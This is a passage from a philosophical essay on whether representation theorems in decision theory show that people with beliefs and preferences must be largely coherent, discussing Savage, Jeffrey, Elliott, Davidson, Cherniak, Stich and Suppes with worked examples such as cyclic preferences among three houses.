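On the actual reading, people do satisfy the axioms, and the resulting p and u describe their attitudes. Experiments on choice count heavily against this, and so does the variety of things that beliefs do. Christensen pointed out that beliefs are connected with fear and anger as well as with preference, and that emotions can interfere with the effect of belief on action. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off the desk. People's desires don't always show in their choices either. Someone may drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but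 not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. We could attribute to her a special love of grocery bargains, but if we count every habit and impulse as part of her utilities, "utility" just means whatever is left of her preferences after removing her beliefs.

The actual reading also makes decision theory's advice pointless. Decision theory tells people with credences and utilities to maximise expected utility, but on this reading anyone who has them already does. Meacham and Weisberg argue that recasting the advice as "have credences and utilities" wouldn't help anyone to choose, because every option maximises expected utility for some pair of credence and utility functions.

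This charge is a good one against the view that agents maximise exactly, but it doesn't count against the view that they must be largely coherent. Similarly, speakers of a language have to get most of its grammar right, but they can still make mistakes worth correcting.

The approximate reading holds that people's preferences come close to satisfying the axioms, and that the probability function p and utility function u of some nearby, coherent preferences come close to describing their attitudes. Meacham and Weisberg object that this is trivially true if "close" is loose enough. For the claim to be interesting, expected utility theory would have to fit people better than other equally abstract theories, and they report that several rivals predict human choices more accurately. The rough truths that remain, such as that people tend to stake more on what they believe more strongly, were common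 knowledge before decision theory existed.

There is also a problem about which coherent preferences are nearby. Reversing any one of the three preferences of the woman with the umbrella removes her cycle, which gives three candidates:

- umbrella, no umbrella, home
- no umbrella, home, umbrella
- home, umbrella, no umbrella

Each ranking agrees with two of her three preferences. Given her utilities from the first section, the two rankings that put the umbrella above going without it require a credence in rain above 0.2, and the third requires one below 0.2. So we can't infer from her being close to coherent whether her credence is above or below 0.2.

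On the counterfactual reading, the theorem describes the attitudes someone would have if her preferences satisfied the axioms. Experiments neither contradict nor support this claim. Meacham and Weisberg compare it to the claim that if humans were perfect utilitarians, they would have no bodily desires. Perhaps they wouldn't, but they might instead have bodily desires and the will to override them. Similarly, people could come to have coherent preferences without probabilistic credences. Even if the counterfactual reading were true, we could learn nothing from it about the credences a person has now. The woman with the umbrella could become coherent by changing her mind about the weather or by coming to dislike staying at home, and these changes would leave her with different credences.

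Finally, one can simply define "credence" and "utility" as the p and u of the theorem. Nothing could refute this stipulative reading. But people who violate the axioms then have no credences, even though they still expect rain and plan around it, so the defined words no longer refer to what we wanted to understand. Meacham and Weisberg argue that the definitions don't improve on our everyday concepts either, because a good replacement should apply to most of the same cases as the original, and this one applies to hardly any. The stipulative reading also makes maximising expected utility a matter of definition, so the question of whether one ought to do it disappears again.

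Meacham and Weisberg acknowledge that they can't examine every possible version of the idea. It matters for the impossibility claim that only on the stipulative reading does an agent who violates the axioms lack credences by definition. Even on that reading, she lacks only what we have agreed to call credences.

### What an interpreter could work out

Philosophers who hope to explain the mind in physical terms have a reason to want more from the theorems. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, imagine an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a woman called Karla and has to work out what she believes, wants and means. Davidson and the philosopher David Lewis both thought that he could start with decision theory. He would learn Karla's preferences from her behaviour, then use a representation theorem to deduce her credences and utilities from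 those preferences.

The theorem would have to meet three conditions. Its axioms must be weak enough that everyone with beliefs and desires satisfies them, or the interpreter will conclude that some believers have no beliefs. They must be strong enough to rule out every wrong interpretation. And the interpreter must be able to apply them without already knowing what is in Karla's mind. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that every existing theorem fails at least one of these conditions, so the interpreter faces a trilemma.

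Jeffrey's theory, which Davidson and Lewis both relied on, has comparatively modest axioms, but under it Karla's preferences don't fully determine her beliefs. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson give the example of two propositions, that it will snow in London and she will have a successful career, and that it will snow in Copenhagen and she will have a successful career. Suppose that Karla likes snow best in London, and that the London proposition has probability 0.4 and desirability 1, while the Copenhagen one has probability 0.5 and desirability 0.2. The transformation from the first section multiplies each probability by 1 + Des/2, so the London proposition's probability becomes 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 and the Copenhagen one's becomes 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55. Her preferences are the same, but the London proposition is now the more probable of the two.

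Hattiangadi and Stefánsson overstate their case when they claim that such a reversal is possible for any two logically independent propositions, provided that neither proposition's probability times its desirability is close to zero. If Karla found the two propositions equally desirable, the transformation would multiply both probabilities by the same factor, so their order could not change. But the interpreter has to work out all her beliefs, and a good many pairs like the one above are enough to make him fail.

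This also makes Karla's language hard to interpret. Davidson's interpreter translates her sentences so that most of what she holds true comes out true. If she holds true whatever she believes to a degree above 0.5, then she holds the London sentence true on the second interpretation but not on the first, so he can't tell which sentences to start from. He could recover a single order of likelihood by assuming that Karla's desires are unbounded, so that for everything she considers there is something she would like better. But it is hard to believe that having beliefs requires having such desires.

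Savage's axioms do yield a unique probability function, but they don't apply to ordinary people. They require Karla to rank the impossible acts described in the first section, including constant acts, which lead to the same outcome whatever happens. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu showed in 2018 that two constant acts are enough. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that even one is too many if Karla thinks a meteorite might soon kill everyone. The act would have to lead to the same outcome in that case as in one where humanity lasts another 200,000 years. The interpreter can't offer her such an act, and it would be odd if she needed an opinion about it to believe that it was raining.

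The remaining proposals need information that the interpreter cannot have. Joyce gets a unique probability function from Jeffrey's theory by adding facts about which propositions Karla thinks are more likely than others. But those are facts about her beliefs, which the interpreter was supposed to discover. Bradley's 1998 theorem adds preferences between conditionals. For example, Karla might prefer learning that if dinner is chicken there will be white wine to learning that if it is beef there will be beer. The interpreter can see whether she takes chicken with white wine or beef with beer when he offers her both, but he can't offer her a choice between the two conditionals.

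A theory of how people actually choose wouldn't help him either. Prospect theory, the best-known such theory, derives "decision weights" from choices. These weights correspond to some credences but don't determine which ones.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson are pessimistic, though they don't claim to have ruled out every future theorem. Weak axioms on preference settle only how probability and utility combine, and separating the two has so far taken either very demanding axioms or information about Karla's mind beyond her preferences. Their argument assumes there is a fact about which kind of snow she thinks likelier. Davidson was less worried, and compared the choice between equally good interpretations to the choice between Fahrenheit and centigrade. The comparison doesn't fit this case well, because both temperature scales give the same answer about which of two days is warmer, while the interpretations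 here differ about which kind of snow Karla thinks likelier.

This gives another reason not to infer that Karla has no attitudes just because we fail to measure them. In the snow example, her beliefs are hard to measure even when her preferences satisfy all of Jeffrey's axioms, and nobody would infer from this that she had no beliefs about snow. None of this shows that an incoherent Karla is possible.

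### Loosening the tie between belief and preference

Savage defined comparative belief by betting preferences. Christensen instead proposed a norm, Informed Preference, under which someone who is more confident of B than of A *ought* to prefer getting a prize if B is true to getting the same prize if A is true. Suppose a man thinks rain is more likely than dry weather but would rather bet on dry weather. Savage's definition makes this combination impossible, while Christensen's principle allows that it can occur but counts it as irrational.

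Christensen used the principle to argue that credences ought to be probabilities. He reasoned that our preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, that our credences ought to match our preferences, and that, by the theorem, only one probability function matches them. Meacham and Weisberg point out that the argument is invalid, because functions that aren't probabilities can match the same preferences. For example, the function f assigns 2 to dry weather and −2/3 to rain, so a woman whose credences followed f would also obey the principle when she bet on dry weather.

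One could defend only the weaker conclusion that credences should put propositions in the right order. For example, if an agent thinks A likelier than B, she should think "A or C" likelier than "B or C" whenever C is incompatible with both. But Meacham and Weisberg find this conclusion more plausible than the preference axioms that are supposed to support it. Even if the argument fails, Christensen's principle is still useful because it lets us describe someone as having beliefs that her preferences don't match.

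Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek go further in separating belief from preference. They imagine a Zen monk who has credences but no preferences, and conclude that we should treat degree of belief as a primitive concept, rather than define it by bets or preferences, and build our theory of rational belief and decision on it. Similarly, Konek notes in *Comparative Probabilities* that on Jeffrey's and Joyce's view, two people in nirvana could be indifferent between everything and still disagree about which of two propositions is more likely.

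If Eriksson and Hájek are right, a person doesn't lose her credences when her preferences violate the axioms. But one can take credence as primitive and still think that having beliefs requires a good deal of coherence, or none. Their monk isn't incoherent, because he has no preferences that could conflict.

Some philosophers deny that such cases separate credence from preference. *Betting against the Zen Monk* (2019) defends an approach that goes back to Ramsey, who took the degree of a belief to be roughly "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". Functionalists, who identify mental states by their causes and effects, can adopt a version of this approach without claiming that preferences alone determine credences. Elliott rejects that claim in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents* because he thinks credences also respond to perception and reasoning. A functionalist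 of this kind could use the fact that the monk heard rain on the roof to attribute to him the belief that it is raining.

Patrick Maher's view, as Konek reports it, is closer to the theorems. On this view, an attribution of credences and utilities is correct if it makes sufficiently good sense of the person's preferences, and better sense than any rival attribution. Since it need not make perfect sense of them, Maher can allow some incoherence, though how much depends on what counts as sufficient.

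### A theorem for frequently irrational agents

The functionalist needs to know how much we can learn about someone's credences and utilities from preferences that are far from ideal. Elliott answers with a representation theorem for people who overlook logical consequences, whose credences needn't be probabilities, and who don't maximise expected utility in complicated choices.

His axioms apply only to outcomes and to simple gambles with two prizes. The gamble [x, P; y] yields x if P is true and y if P is false. Three background assumptions specify which gambles are included. The main one is that the agent believes each prize implies the condition on which she wins it, as "a dry walk home" implies that it doesn't rain. The ten axioms about preference require the following.

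- Enough gambles: for every P there is a gamble on P whose prizes differ in value. Prizes of any two values also appear together in some even-chance gamble, meaning one on a proposition that she thinks as likely as not.
- Order: her preferences over the outcomes and simple gambles are complete and transitive.
- Measurable differences: four axioms ensure that even-chance gambles reveal how far apart outcomes are in value, in the way that Ramsey's did. For instance, it makes no difference which even-chance proposition a gamble uses, or which prize goes with its truth.
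- Betweenness: no gamble is better than its best prize or worse than its worst.
- Matching: every gamble is exactly as good as some outcome or some even-chance gamble.
- Consistency: the credence in P that we calculate from a gamble on P doesn't depend on the prizes.
- Equivalence: she treats two propositions alike if she believes that each implies the other.

An agent who satisfies all of these has exactly one credence function Cr, and a utility function U that is unique except for its zero and unit, such that she values simple gambles at their expected utility. For any gamble with prizes of different value,

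Cr(P) = (U([x, P; y]) − U(y)) / (U(x) − U(y)).

If an agent wins the better of two prizes when P is true and the worse one when P is false, and the gamble's utility for her is three quarters of the way from the worse prize's utility to the better one's, then her credence in P is 0.75.

Cr need not be a probability function. Adapting Elliott's example, suppose the best prize has utility 1 and the worst 0, and a woman values the gamble on rain at 0.75 and the gamble on "rain or snow" at 0.25. Her credences are then 0.75 in rain and 0.25 in "rain or snow", even though the first entails the second. This violates no axiom, because apart from propositions she takes to be equivalent, the only logical relation that constrains her credences is the one between a proposition and its negation. She could even have less than full credence in a tautology if she didn't recognise it as one.

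The theorem also covers some preferences that violate independence, such as those of the man in the previous section who wanted his sure $1 million. Suppose his utilities for $0, $1 million and $3 million are 0, 0.55 and 1, and his credence that he will win is 0.4 when the chance is one in three, 0.5 when it is even, and 0.6 when it is two in three. Then he prefers the sure million to an even chance of $3 million, because 0.55 is greater than 0.5, and he prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because 0.4 is greater than 0.33. If three tickets each have a one-in-three chance and exactly one will win, his credences in the three add up to 1.2, which violates the laws of probability but not Elliott's axioms.

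This tolerance has limits. Like Ramsey's method, the theorem always assigns P and not-P credences that sum to 1. It also assumes that the agent neither seeks nor avoids risk in simple gambles. And Cr is unique only given the expected-utility rule, so we could still replace Cr with 9Cr + 1 and change the rule as before.

Elliott regards the consistency axiom as the least plausible of the ten, because it requires great precision and implies a restricted form of independence. If we drop it, we get a range instead of a single credence. Suppose a woman values one gamble on rain halfway between its worse and better prizes, and another a quarter of the way from the worse prize to the better. Her range for rain is then 1/4 to 1/2. A third gamble that she valued a fifth of the way up would widen the range to between 1/5 and 1/2. Elliott takes the range to contain her credence, not to be identical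 to it, provided that she roughly maximises expected utility when she evaluates simple gambles. She may have a precise credence and apply it erratically, or she may have no precise credence.

We can also drop the matching axiom, but then some gambles have no exact value and again yield only a range. We can drop completeness too, as long as the gaps in the agent's preferences can be filled in a way that satisfies the other axioms for constructing utilities. Each of these changes makes the results vaguer. At the extreme, if her values for gambles on rain varied all the way from their worst prizes to their best, her range would be 0 to 1, and we would have learned nothing about her credence in rain. As the range widens, there is no sharp point at which she stops having a credence.

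An interpreter who knew only the physical facts couldn't rely on this theorem alone. Elliott acknowledges that the interpreter would first have to know which propositions Karla has credences in. On Elliott's preferred reading of the axioms, the interpreter would also need to know which propositions she believes imply which others. Her preferences can rule out some hypotheses about these beliefs, and assuming that the beliefs are generally accurate can rule out more. The theorem suits ordinary people much better than Savage's does, but it still requires the kind of information that Hattiangadi and Stefánsson don't allow their interpreter.

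The theorem shows that we can represent someone as having definite credences and utilities even if her credences aren't probabilities and many of her complicated choices are irrational. Elliott thinks ordinary people are most likely to come close to maximising expected utility when choosing between these simple gambles. He still assumes transitivity, because without it we couldn't place the outcomes on a single utility scale and calculate credences from their positions on it.

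Elliott nevertheless thinks that preferences themselves can be intransitive. If someone prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, and is indifferent about everything else, he would say that she has preferences but no overall utilities. He adds that she might still have utilities that hold only in a particular context. The woman with the umbrella could want it more than going without it when those are her options, and less than her sofa when she could stay at home, even though no number measures how much she wants it in general.

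## Does having beliefs and preferences at all require being largely coherent?

In *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Davidson defends the constitutive claim that being largely coherent is part of what it is to have beliefs, desires and preferences. This view is stricter than Elliott's. If Davidson is right, it may explain why nobody could have preferences far from the axioms, which neither the representation theorems nor the money pump explains. His main argument, in the 1985 essay "Incoherence and Irrationality", has four steps.

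1. What makes an attitude the attitude it is includes its causal relations to things in the world and its relations to the agent's other attitudes.
2. Many of its relations to other attitudes are rational ones. For example, believing that it is about to rain and wanting to stay dry give someone a reason to take an umbrella.
3. A supposed attitude that lacked these relations in general would not be that attitude.
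4. So a creature with attitudes must be largely rational.

Suppose we say that a man believes it is about to rain. He wants to stay dry, but he goes out without his umbrella. He agrees that rain is always heavy, but he doesn't expect heavy rain. He hangs out the washing and plans a picnic. Any one of these might be a lapse. But if nothing he did or thought fitted the belief, we would have no ground for saying that he held it, rather than some other belief or none at all.

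The argument allows for irrationality, which Davidson describes as a conflict among a person's own attitudes. He once came home from work at Princeton and walked into the house next door, a mirror image of his own. When his neighbour's wife offered him a drink, he thought how kind she was to do so in his house. He decided that his wife had moved the furniture, and then that she had bought some more. None of these beliefs was irrational by itself, but combining them was, because he normally looked for another hypothesis when his explanations became so strange. His irrationality therefore depended on his having standards to depart from.

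### Three houses

The same essay extends the argument to decision theory, with an example about renting a house. A large house costs $1,000 a month, a medium one $800 and a small one $600. The renter prefers the large house to the medium one and the medium one to the small one, since each step up in size is worth $200 to her. But she prefers the small house to the large one, because $400 is too much to pay for the difference. Her preferences are cyclic, like those of Mr. S., who had to choose between three jobs, but in this example she gets to reply to the criticism of her preferences.

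Davidson imagines telling her that her preferences are inconsistent according to decision theory. She replies that those are his standards, not hers. He says that she ought to choose a house to which she prefers no other, and that there isn't one. She answers that it depends on which houses are available, and that she knows which she would take from each pair. When he asks what she would take if all three were available, she says the large one. He objects that she prefers the small one to it. She says she does, but only when those are the only two available.

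This is a better defence than it may seem, because she has a definite answer for every set of houses and so can always choose. But her answers are odd. If the medium house becomes unavailable, she will switch from the large house to the small one, even though she was never going to take the medium one. Davidson admits that he might have trouble explaining why this is irrational. He could threaten her with a Dutch book, a set of bets on which she would lose whatever happened, but he thinks that argument needs many questionable assumptions.

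He decides that his mistake was trying to persuade her to accept the principles of decision theory, because "everyone does subscribe to those principles, whether he knows it or not." When people act against these principles, as they sometimes do, they are acting against their own. He says the same about basic logic and about the principle of total evidence, which tells us to accept the hypothesis that all our evidence supports. Later in the essay he calls the word "subscribe" misleading, because nobody can decide whether to accept such principles. Anyone able to decide anything already conforms to them most of the time.

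It is hard to see how this applies to the woman looking for a house. In another of Davidson's examples, he stays up late arguing about politics although he judges that the reasons for stopping are stronger, so he violates his own standard. The woman makes no such judgement about her preferences. She has thought about the cycle, heard the objection and rejected it. Transitivity could be her own standard only in the sense that most of her other preferences conform to it, and people can follow a pattern most of the time without treating exceptions as mistakes.

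Davidson's account of contradictory beliefs doesn't fit her either. He thinks someone can believe a proposition and also believe its negation, but only by failing to consider the two together, and that nobody can knowingly believe a plain contradiction. She has considered her three preferences together and kept them all. Either cyclic preferences are not inconsistent in the way contradictory beliefs are, or she is a counterexample to his account.

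### The comparison with length

Fifteen years earlier, in "Mental Events" (reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001), Davidson had compared the conditions for having attitudes to the conditions for measuring length. Measuring length requires "longer than" to be transitive and some test of which of two things is longer. He leaves the test unspecified, but suppose we stand two rods side by side on a table and see which is higher. Transitivity and this test together imply that we will never find three rods a, b and c such that a stands higher than b, b higher than c, and c higher than a.

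If we seemed to find three such rods, we could give up the law, but then we would have no use for the concept of length. We could give up the test, but then it would be unclear what we had meant by calling one rod longer than another. Or we could decide the rods were not rigid and had stretched or shrunk between comparisons. Davidson thinks we don't have to settle on one of these answers. In his view, the laws of measurement are part of the idea of a rigid physical object. Similarly, he argues, we can attribute an attitude to someone only as part of a workable theory of that person's beliefs, desires, intentions and decisions.

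In "Psychology as Philosophy" (1974), Davidson compares the transitivity of preference with that of "heavier than". He says it is hard to describe an experiment that would persuade us that "heavier than" isn't transitive. He grants that preference is a less extreme case, but doubts that we can say clearly what should convince us that a man preferred a to b, b to c and c to a at the same time. His reason is that attributing a preference makes good sense only against a background of coherent attitudes.

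But suppose the three rods kept giving the same results, however carefully we repeated the test. No lengths in centimetres would fit the results, but the rods would still exist, and a would still stand higher than b whenever we put those two together. Chess results can behave like this. If Ann usually beats Ben, Ben usually beats Cal and Cal usually beats Ann, no single rating for each player will predict who usually wins, even though the games took place.

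So if transitivity failed, a scale of length wouldn't apply to the rods. Similarly, a utility scale doesn't apply to a person with cyclic preferences, as Elliott already accepts. To conclude that nobody has cyclic preferences, Davidson would need to show that preferring one thing to another is like one rod being longer than another, and not like one player beating another at chess, which can go in a circle. His comparison assumes this without showing it.

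It would also prove too much. Given some further assumptions that measurement needs, Davidson says, we can't consistently rank any object by length unless transitivity holds without exception. He adds in a later essay, "What Thought Requires", that a single failure would leave us unjustified in talking of physical lengths. If preferences worked the same way, the woman's one cycle about houses would mean she had no preferences at all, and nobody could ever violate transitivity. Davidson does not accept this, since he thinks people sometimes violate the principles of decision theory. Lee (2010), in *Reclaiming Davidson's Methodological Rationalism as Galilean Idealization in Psychology*, attributes the parallel claim about preferences to him, but the sentence she quotes is only about length.

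### Interpreting a stranger with Jeffrey's theory

Davidson also gives coherence a more technical role. In "A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action" (1980), he describes how an interpreter could begin to understand a stranger. The interpreter starts with evidence about which of two sentences the stranger would rather have true, which he can get without understanding either sentence. Ramsey's method relies on gambles, and the interpreter could not tell that a sentence described a gamble until he understood much of the stranger's language. So Davidson uses Jeffrey's theory, which needs no gambles.

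A tautology such as "I will get a pay rise or I won't" can be true in two ways. If we set its desirability at 0, Jeffrey's averaging rule implies that for any sentence s,

p(s)Des(s) + [1 − p(s)]Des(not-s) = 0,

and therefore

p(s) = 1 / [1 − Des(s)/Des(not-s)].

Suppose getting a pay rise has desirability 3 for the stranger and not getting one has desirability −1. Then she gives the pay rise a probability of 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. If the two desirabilities were 3 and 1, the same formula would give 1/(1 − 3) = −0.5, which is not a probability. So an agent who fits the theory never prefers both a sentence and its negation to a tautology.

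Davidson uses this fact to identify the logical words in her language. A certain pattern of preferences between sentences shows that one of her words means "not both", and the interpreter can define "not", "and" and "or" using that word. He can then calculate how probable and how desirable she finds each sentence. Finally, he looks at what in her surroundings affects these probabilities. If she becomes confident of a sentence whenever the coffee is ready, he may conclude that it means the coffee is ready.

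But if the stranger really did prefer both a sentence and its negation to a tautology, the interpreter would never find out. He would conclude that the word he had taken for "not" meant something else, and if no word in her language fitted the required pattern, he could not begin to interpret her. An interpreter who relies on this method alone will therefore either judge a person coherent or fail to interpret them, whether or not they are coherent.

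Davidson acknowledges that the theory would be true only of perfect logicians. He claims that *if* it is true of someone, we can use it to interpret her. It does not follow that we can interpret her *only* if it is true of her. He also says that real interpreters never have enough of the evidence that the method requires but always have a great deal of other evidence. Since people do understand one another, there must be ways of interpreting someone that don't require her to be a perfect logician. They may still require her to be largely coherent, but Davidson's method cannot show that they do.

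### Attitudes, or our attributions of them?

Davidson often writes about which beliefs and preferences we can intelligibly attribute to someone, and these may differ from the ones she has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism*, he holds that better interpretations are those made in light of the constitutive ideal of rationality. Similarly, an editor working on a damaged manuscript prefers a reading that makes sense to one that doesn't. She is usually right to do so, but the scribe may have written nonsense.

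Davidson has two ways to argue from how we attribute attitudes to what it takes to have them. One is the four-step argument, whose first premise is about what makes something an attitude, not how we find out that someone has it. The other is to say that there is nothing more to having an attitude than what the best interpretation would attribute. In her introduction to *Problems of Rationality*, Marcia Cavell says that we have no other concept of what beliefs and desires are "really" like. If so, the comparison with the manuscript fails, because the scribe's words are there whatever the editor decides, while there are no attitudes beyond those the best interpretation would attribute.

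Even on this view, the best interpretation could include a cycle. Suppose that an interpreter knew everything about the woman looking for a house, including what she would choose from each pair and what she says about it. To give her a transitive ranking, he would have to say that she was wrong or insincere about at least one preference. But she can give an easily understood reason for each of the three. If the best interpretation is the most intelligible one, a cycle with a reason for each of its parts may well be better than a ranking with an unexplained mistake. In the dialogue, Davidson describes her preferences as she does and then argues with her, rather than reinterpreting them.

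### Does "largely coherent" include transitive?

Davidson says he has oversimplified by writing as if there were a short, definite list of basic principles of rationality. There is no such list, and different backgrounds can make "various forms of battiness comprehensible." This makes the constitutive claim easier to believe but less useful for proving that thoroughly incoherent preferences are impossible, since a mind might be largely coherent while its preferences were not.

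A painter might have seven colours spaced evenly around a wheel and, of any two, prefer the one that is at most three places clockwise from the other. For each colour, she would then like three others better and three less. Of the 35 possible trios, 14 form cycles, which is the most that preferences among seven options can contain. But a single short rule describes all her preferences, and anyone who knows it can predict which of two tubes of paint she will take. The rule makes sense of her choices because the rest of her mind is coherent. She can tell the colours apart, and she believes that if she reaches for the red tube she will get the red paint.

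The four-step argument gives us no reason to reject this description. The argument relies on the fact that an attitude's content depends on other attitudes. For example, someone who had no idea what water was could not believe that it was about to rain. But the painter's preference for orange over red has the same content whether or not she also prefers red to green. To have that preference, she must be able to recognise orange and red, and the preference must tend to make her take the orange tube when she is offered those two.

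Davidson could reply that nobody's preferences could all be like the painter's. When we explain that she bought a certain tube because she liked it best, we assume that the shop had no other tube she liked better, but for each of her seven colours there is another she prefers. If her preferences about where to live, what to eat and whom to talk to were all arranged in the same way, we could explain hardly anything she did by saying that she preferred it to the alternatives. This is a serious objection to the idea that all of an agent's preferences could belong to cycles. It is less serious if the agent, like the woman looking for a house, has a further rule for choosing among more than two options, because she would then act predictably and we could often say why.

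The argument gives even less support to independence. The man who wants his sure $1 million violates it, yet it is easy to understand his preferences and why someone might have them. Davidson doesn't say which decision theory contains the principles that everyone holds. His remark that all thinking creatures share his basic standards suggests the single-theory reading of the impossibility claim, on which one theory nearly fits every possible agent. If different backgrounds can make different people intelligible, he could establish at most the agent-by-agent reading, on which different people may need different theories.

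### Some rationality or a great deal?

The rain example shows that a belief needs some rational connections to other attitudes. Davidson concludes something stronger, that an agent conforms to the basic norms most of the time. Christopher Cherniak defended the weaker claim in *Minimal Rationality* (1986). On his view, a person with beliefs and desires must make some of the appropriate inferences and remove some of the inconsistencies in her beliefs, but she need not make or remove them all.

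Cherniak argues that having beliefs can't require complete consistency, because people have limited time and memory. Suppose someone checked whether 100 logically independent beliefs were consistent by writing out a truth table, with a row for every combination of truth and falsity. The table would have 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Even at a trillion rows a second, checking them all would take about 40 billion years. There are faster methods for many sets of beliefs, but no one could ensure that everything she believed was consistent.

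Davidson can accept all this, because he never required perfect consistency. He says an interpreter should assume someone's beliefs are consistent "up to a point at least". He could also point out that some incoherence is too obvious to be excused by a lack of time. The woman with three houses needs only a few seconds to notice her cycle, whereas someone who has ranked 100 things in pairs may never find the cycles in their rankings.

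But if Davidson answers in this way, he and Cherniak may disagree about little. His best argument for requiring more is that each attitude depends on many others. As he says, we can't attribute to someone the thought that a piece of ice is melting unless she has many true beliefs about ice, such as that it is cold and solid. In "Mental Events", he adds that too much confusion "leaves nothing to be confused about". These are good reasons to think that a believer must get many things right, but not that she must get most things right. A person might have hundreds of sensible beliefs about ice and thousands of foolish ones about astrology, and it would still be clear what she thought about ice.

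### Whose standards?

In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), Stephen Stich objects that our ability to describe someone as having beliefs depends on how similar she is to us, not on how rational she is. We easily understand someone who makes arithmetic mistakes that we might make ourselves. Someone who reasoned very differently would be hard to describe with our sentences, even if she reasoned better. If she were too different to count as having beliefs, she might still have states that guided her behaviour much as beliefs guide ours, and Stich doubts that it would matter much that they weren't beliefs.

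Davidson could agree with much of this. He writes that an interpreter must start by assuming that the other person is much like himself, and that the norms of rationality are our norms because there are no others. He would add that we can recognise someone's mistake as a kind we make too only after we have found a great deal of agreement with them. For example, to recognise a mistake in multiplication when someone writes that 7 × 8 is 54, we have to know that they are multiplying.

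Davidson would probably respond to the point about states that merely resemble beliefs with his example of monkeys that give a certain cry when there is danger. Sometimes a monkey gives the cry when there is none. Davidson says this is an error only if the monkey believes there is danger. Otherwise, it has only responded to a stimulus that usually accompanies danger. Similarly, a state without the rational relations of a belief could make someone act, but she could not be mistaken in having it. This difference gives Davidson a reason not to call such a state a belief.

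Stich's objection is stronger when applied to preferences. Many of us find the woman's reasoning about the three houses appealing, and might have the same preferences if we weren't careful. Davidson usually treats finding people similar to oneself and finding them coherent as the same task for an interpreter. In this case the tasks differ, because an interpreter looking for similarity should attribute the cycle to her, while one looking for coherence should try to avoid attributing it.

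### Preferences without speech

Patrick Suppes, who had run experiments on decisions with Davidson in the 1950s, thought that we could discover preferences without interpreting anyone's speech. In *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, Suppes (1985) discusses Davidson's example of a man who takes an apple when he could have had a pear. The man may prefer apples, or red things, or whatever is on his left. Davidson concluded that a test of decision theory must include a theory of what the man's words mean. Suppes replies that any experimenter has to rule out other explanations, including a physicist who thinks that a certain force is moving particles in a cloud chamber. The theory of experimental design exists to help with this, and psychologists use it to find out which foods and sugar solutions animals prefer, without any speech to interpret.

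Suppose an experimenter repeatedly offers a monkey an apple and a pear, swapping their positions and varying their colours, and finds that it nearly always takes the apple. She does the same with a pear and a fig, and the monkey takes the pear. She has now attributed two preferences to it without assuming that it will take the apple over the fig. It might take either when she offers them together, though she may expect it to take the apple.

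A defender of Davidson could reply that this experimenter assumes coherence too. When the monkey takes the apple from the left and then from the right, she infers that it wants the apple. She could instead have inferred that it first wanted whatever was on its left and then changed its mind, so she has to assume that what it wants is fairly stable. That is a fair point, but it only supports requiring the monkey to respond in much the same way to the same pair of fruits, which is much weaker than transitivity, since transitivity concerns three different pairs.

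Davidson's other reply is that the monkey has no beliefs at all. As Suppes reports, Davidson held that a creature with beliefs must have the concept of belief and be able to interpret language. Suppes thinks this goes against common sense and what we know about children. A dog waits at the door because it expects its mistress. A child who has begun to crawl learns what it can and can't do long before it speaks, and at about 22 months it may still be saying only one word at a time. Davidson can insist that none of these creatures has beliefs or preferences, but then anyone who thinks a dog does have preferences can't use his argument to determine how coherent they must be.

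### From falsifiable assumption to necessary truth

Davidson did not always think coherence was necessary. Lee points out that in *Decision Making* (1957), written with Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel, Davidson treated it as an assumption that experiments could refute. The three assumed that people maximise expected utility, that their preferences are transitive and that their utilities stay the same during an experiment. They described such conditions as greatly simplified and said one could test whether a person satisfied them by observing his decisions. If the predictions failed, they would have to revise the model, their interpretation of it in terms of actual choices, or both.

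Lee compares this to the way Galileo's successors use frictionless planes. A physicist knows that every real surface has friction, but she leaves it out to make the problem easier and puts it back later. The sociologist Max Weber recommended a similar method for studying people. To analyse a panic on the stock exchange, one first works out what traders would have done if they had been calm and rational, and then explains why they did something else. One can use this method without believing that traders are usually rational.

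In experiments, people's choices became more consistent with repetition. Davidson could not construct a formal theory to explain these results, so he gave up experimental psychology. According to Lee, he could have treated the results as a local failure of a simplified model. Instead, he came to regard the model's assumptions as conditions for attributing beliefs and desires to anyone. Lee sees this as an attempt to protect a research programme from awkward evidence. She also sees his later proposal this way, that the mind has partly separate compartments, which would allow one person to have conflicting beliefs.

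The second charge is weaker than the first. Lee acknowledges that Davidson did not directly discuss the experiments on irrationality that she has in mind. Davidson also had other reasons to want an account of irrationality, because he had been writing about weakness of will since 1969 and first presented the idea of compartments in a 1978 lecture to psychoanalysts. Even if he came to his argument after a disappointment, it could still be sound.

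Her history matters more because it offers a different explanation of why interpreters assume coherence. They may do so because the assumption is useful, like the assumption that a plane has no friction. Davidson could reply that a physicist can measure friction without assuming that there isn't any, but we can identify an incoherent preference only after attributing many other attitudes to the person, which requires assuming that most of them are coherent.

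This is a good reply to anyone who thinks we could give up every assumption of rationality at once, but it does not show that we must keep any particular one. Lee describes psychologists who assume that their subjects follow the rational norms of conversation when interpreting a question. If subjects turn out not to follow one of these norms in a certain setting, the psychologists revise it and continue to rely on the others. An interpreter could treat transitivity the same way. Knowing a woman's beliefs and how she chooses between any two houses, the interpreter could find out whether her preferences among three houses form a cycle.

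## Does the answer depend on what a preference is?

The painter's preferences among her seven colours formed many cycles, but one short rule produced them all. A hypothetical creature could instead make choices that follow no rule. It can tell twenty options apart, which makes 190 pairs, and its memory holds a fixed table with an entry for each pair, set by a single coin toss. When the creature faces an apple and a pear, it looks up the entry and takes the apple, whatever the day and whichever side the apple is on. Its choices are perfectly reliable, but they form hundreds of cycles, since about a quarter of the 1,140 trios in such a table usually form a cycle.

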